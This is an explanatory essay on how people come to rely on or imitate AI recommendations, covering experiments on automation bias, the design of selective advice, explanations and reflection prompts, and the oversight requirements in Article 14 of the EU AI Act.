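People are more likely to keep their initial judgement when they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers from 27 people who had first disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so confidence made people keep their answers whether or not those answers were correct.

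Experts who have their own assessment also shift towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts' independent assessments and the AI's value had about equal weight in their assisted estimates. The experts moved towards the AI whether this improved their estimate or made it worse, and they moved further under time pressure.

In experiments by Noti and Chen, Glickman and Sharot, and von Felten and colleagues, people gave their own answer before they saw the model's output, and they still came to imitate it. None of these experiments included a comparison group that saw the same output straight away, so judging first may still slow imitation. It could also speed it up, because answering a question and then seeing an answer is a good way to learn that answer, whether or not it is right.

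The remedy also takes time, because people have to consider each case before the aid can help. If they respond by entering a rough guess and waiting for the output, the extra step uses the court's time without giving it an independent opinion.

### When a recommendation becomes a default

Someone may have a sound judgement and still not act on it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a recommendation as a default that people can be penalised for departing from. A judge who wrongly releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice suffers more than one who makes the same mistake while following its advice. The extra penalty may be an audit or a public outcry. It may also be psychological, because people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and the recommendation becomes the point from which they measure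 losses.

Let *c*₁ be the cost of detaining someone who would have turned up, and *c*₂ the cost of releasing someone who does not. Let *Δ* be the judge's extra cost for a mistaken release against a recommendation to detain. Given such a recommendation, the judge releases a defendant only if the risk is no higher than

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *Δ*)

If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 1 and *Δ* is zero, this threshold is 50%. If *Δ* is 1, it falls to 33%. The judge will then detain a defendant whose risk she puts at 40% after considering the algorithm's advice, although release would be better by the court's own standard. She still knows things about the defendant that the algorithm doesn't, but that knowledge no longer affects her decision.

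Recommendations also give the judge useful information, so they can help overall despite this distortion. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, giving no recommendations works better than any way of giving them. They propose that the algorithm recommend detention less often when judges are reluctant to overrule it, or that it give a neutral "don't know" in uncertain cases. An algorithm that normally displays risk scores can hide the middling ones, which are the least useful for deciding what to do. The judge then has no default in close cases.

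In one of their examples, the judge and the algorithm each hold half of the relevant information, the costs are as above, and *Δ* is 1. Hiding the middle third of scores then removes half of the loss that the judge's excessive caution causes. If *Δ* were zero, hiding those scores would only make decisions worse.

This model describes what people choose, and its judge never learns anything from the algorithm, so it gives no reason to expect selective advice to prevent imitation. It also suggests that a court could reduce *Δ* directly by treating a mistaken release the same way whatever the score had been. McLaughlin and Spiess's silent algorithm only approximates this remedy.

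### Tests of rules for withholding advice

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, trained a rule to estimate how much a model's help would reduce people's errors on each case. The rule shows the help only where the estimate is positive, and gives priority to the largest estimated benefits when there is a limit on how often help can appear. It predicts how an average person would do and, unlike Noti and Chen's learned rule, does not need the person's own answer first.

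The researchers first tested the rule for when to show help on decisions that people had already made with and without it. People identified fraudulent emails correctly about 79% of the time without help and 76% with constant help. Accuracy was about 81% when the rule could show help for up to 30% of emails. Help was more useful on average with noisy photographs, where accuracy rose from 77% without help to 85% with constant help. It reached about 86% when the rule could show help for up to 90% of the photographs.

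On the emails, a simpler rule that showed help on the most uncertain cases never did better than giving no help. Seeing the model's answer does not necessarily improve people's answers on the cases they find hard.

Giacchetta and colleagues then had 545 people classify 20 emails or 20 photographs each. For some participants the rule determined when advice appeared, while others requested it themselves, up to the same limit. With photographs, accuracy was 80% under the rule and 77% when people requested advice. With emails the figures were 82% and 83%, not a significant difference. The rule may have had no significant advantage with emails partly because people followed 85% of the advice that arrived unasked, compared with 96% of the advice they requested. The study had no live group that always or never received advice, and it did not test whether anyone's unassisted judgement changed.

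Withholding AI predictions can make people less accurate. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an online fact-checking experiment that measured how often people classified statements correctly with and without seeing an AI's probability that each was true. When people had to decide every case, showing them the probability every time worked best, and people who never saw it were significantly less accurate. Simplifying the probability into three levels, such as likely false, uncertain and likely true, barely reduced accuracy.

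The answer changed when the AI could decide the cases it was confident about and people judged only the uncertain ones. Hiding the AI's view of those uncertain cases then made no detectable difference to accuracy. This arrangement could protect independent judgement well, because people cannot copy estimates they never see. But nobody would check the confident cases, where a rare and serious error could pass unnoticed.

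Better models also weaken the case for involving people in such tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, people and AI together did only negligibly better than the AI alone.

### What does selective advice cost?

If people are right in 90% of cases with advice and 80% without it, withholding advice from a random tenth of cases lowers accuracy by one percentage point (0.1 × 10). A clerk with 2,000 files a year would make 20 more mistakes. A rule that withholds advice where it helps least would lower accuracy by less, and the recorded email decisions show that it can even raise it.

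But a tenth is probably too small a share to prevent imitation, because Noti and Chen's participants converged substantially on the model even when they saw only some of its estimates. People under the learned rule kept their zero ratings, which was the most hopeful sign.

Selective advice can also make people less independent when advice does appear. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, it made self-rated experts more willing to accept recommendations, which is welcome if the recommendations are good. Those participants had read that the AI would advise when it judged its input to be beneficial, although the researchers chose at random which decisions came without advice. The experiment therefore tested the combined effect of withholding advice and explaining this in a way that flattered the AI. A clerk who believes that the system gives advice only when it is valuable has a reason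 to give each score more weight.

### Explanations and prompts to reflect

Explanations of a model's output have made no significant difference, on average, to how well people and AI perform together. This finding comes from the 2024 meta-analysis that compared people working with AI to people or AI alone, as reported by Vicente and Matute. An explanation might let people see when a model has gone wrong, for example by showing that a score depends on someone else's convictions. But results vary between studies, and in some, explanations increased over-reliance.

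One likely reason is that explanations also persuade people. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students abandoned correct answers more often after a conversation with an AI than after seeing only its answer. An explanation could also make imitation easier, because a clerk who learns why the model rates young defendants as risky can apply the same reasoning to the next file. Neither the meta-analysis nor the experiments on acquired bias tested this.

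Prompts to reflect are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and others in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. Because participants received both, the benefit may have come mostly from the reflection. The result covers only decisions made with the AI's help, so it doesn't show whether people judge better later without it.

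Extra work can weaken independent judgement if only people who disagree with the machine have to do it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more of the wrong suggestions than those who did not. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, departing from the default took more effort. An employer who asks staff to justify every override, but never to justify agreement, should expect a similar result.

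Paying people for accuracy is another way to encourage thought, but the results conflict. Bonuses had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying for correct answers made people request AI advice less, override it more, and answer more accurately with it. Their willingness to say "I don't know" still stayed below the level seen without advice. Employers can pay for accuracy only where they learn the right answer, and there they could also provide outcome feedback.

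Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI mattered more than incentives. Participants who were sceptical of AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate than those who favoured it. An employer could choose sceptics as reviewers, but the study does not show that making someone more sceptical would have the same benefit. Sceptical reviewers may also do worse where the AI is usually right and they are not.

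### Practice without the model

None of the experiments on acquired bias tested whether regular sessions without the model help people maintain unassisted judgement. The nearest evidence is mixed. Working alone first did not protect people from bias in Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiment. The Polish endoscopists did many colonoscopies without their AI tool, and their unassisted detection rate still fell, though the tool may not have been the cause. However, Chinese medical novices who lost AI assistance partway through their diagnostic work became more accurate and shared fewer errors.

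Timing may explain part of this, because practice before exposure cannot correct errors that people have not yet picked up from the model. Later practice can correct them, but only if something shows people that they are wrong. Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the AI's error through 40 unassisted samples with no significant improvement, so without outcome feedback people might simply practise the errors they have copied.

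A court could instead use old files with known outcomes, including some that the model had got badly wrong, because seeing a failure made people in Manzey and colleagues' experiments check more. This would mainly require staff time, and the files would cover only defendants who were released.

Protection against outages is rarely enough to justify having people practise unassisted on live cases. Suppose that working unassisted on a tenth of files stops clerks' unassisted accuracy from falling by 6 points, and the system is down one day in a hundred. The practice prevents a loss of 0.06 of a point in overall accuracy during outages, but lowers it by about one point the rest of the time. A better reason for the practice is to keep clerks able to notice the model's errors, and its value then depends on how serious those errors are.

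### What does EU law require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. This last requirement applies in particular to systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions.

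Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for many high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second. Whether Article 14 applies to a system therefore depends on the kind of system and on whether the proposal is adopted. The transparency and safety duties for general-purpose models follow a separate timetable.

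Warnings reduced the errors people made without the AI in Vicente and Matute's experiments, so awareness has some value even against errors that people have learned. But knowing that a model makes mistakes is not enough. In the first experiment, the group given no accuracy information estimated the AI's error rate most accurately (22%, when the true rate was 16.7%) but followed its errors most often. In the second, 82% of the unwarned participants said they had noticed errors, yet the unwarned group still misclassified 28% of the affected samples once the AI was gone.

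People can also underestimate a model's influence on them or fail to acknowledge it, as Glickman and Sharot's participants and the analysts in Anthropic's experiment did. A clerk who accepts that automation bias exists and watches carefully for it could still find no sign of it in a first estimate made before seeing the score.

The Act's definition fits that situation poorly, because it concerns reliance on an output, and a clerk who imitates the model may not be looking at an output. The power to override the model also does not help if the clerk no longer disagrees with it. Vicente and Matute note that current legislation does not specify what counts as adequate human supervision. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to compare overseers' unassisted judgements with those of people who have never used the system, so a provider could meet the article's awareness requirement without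 finding out whether the overseers had begun to judge as the system does.
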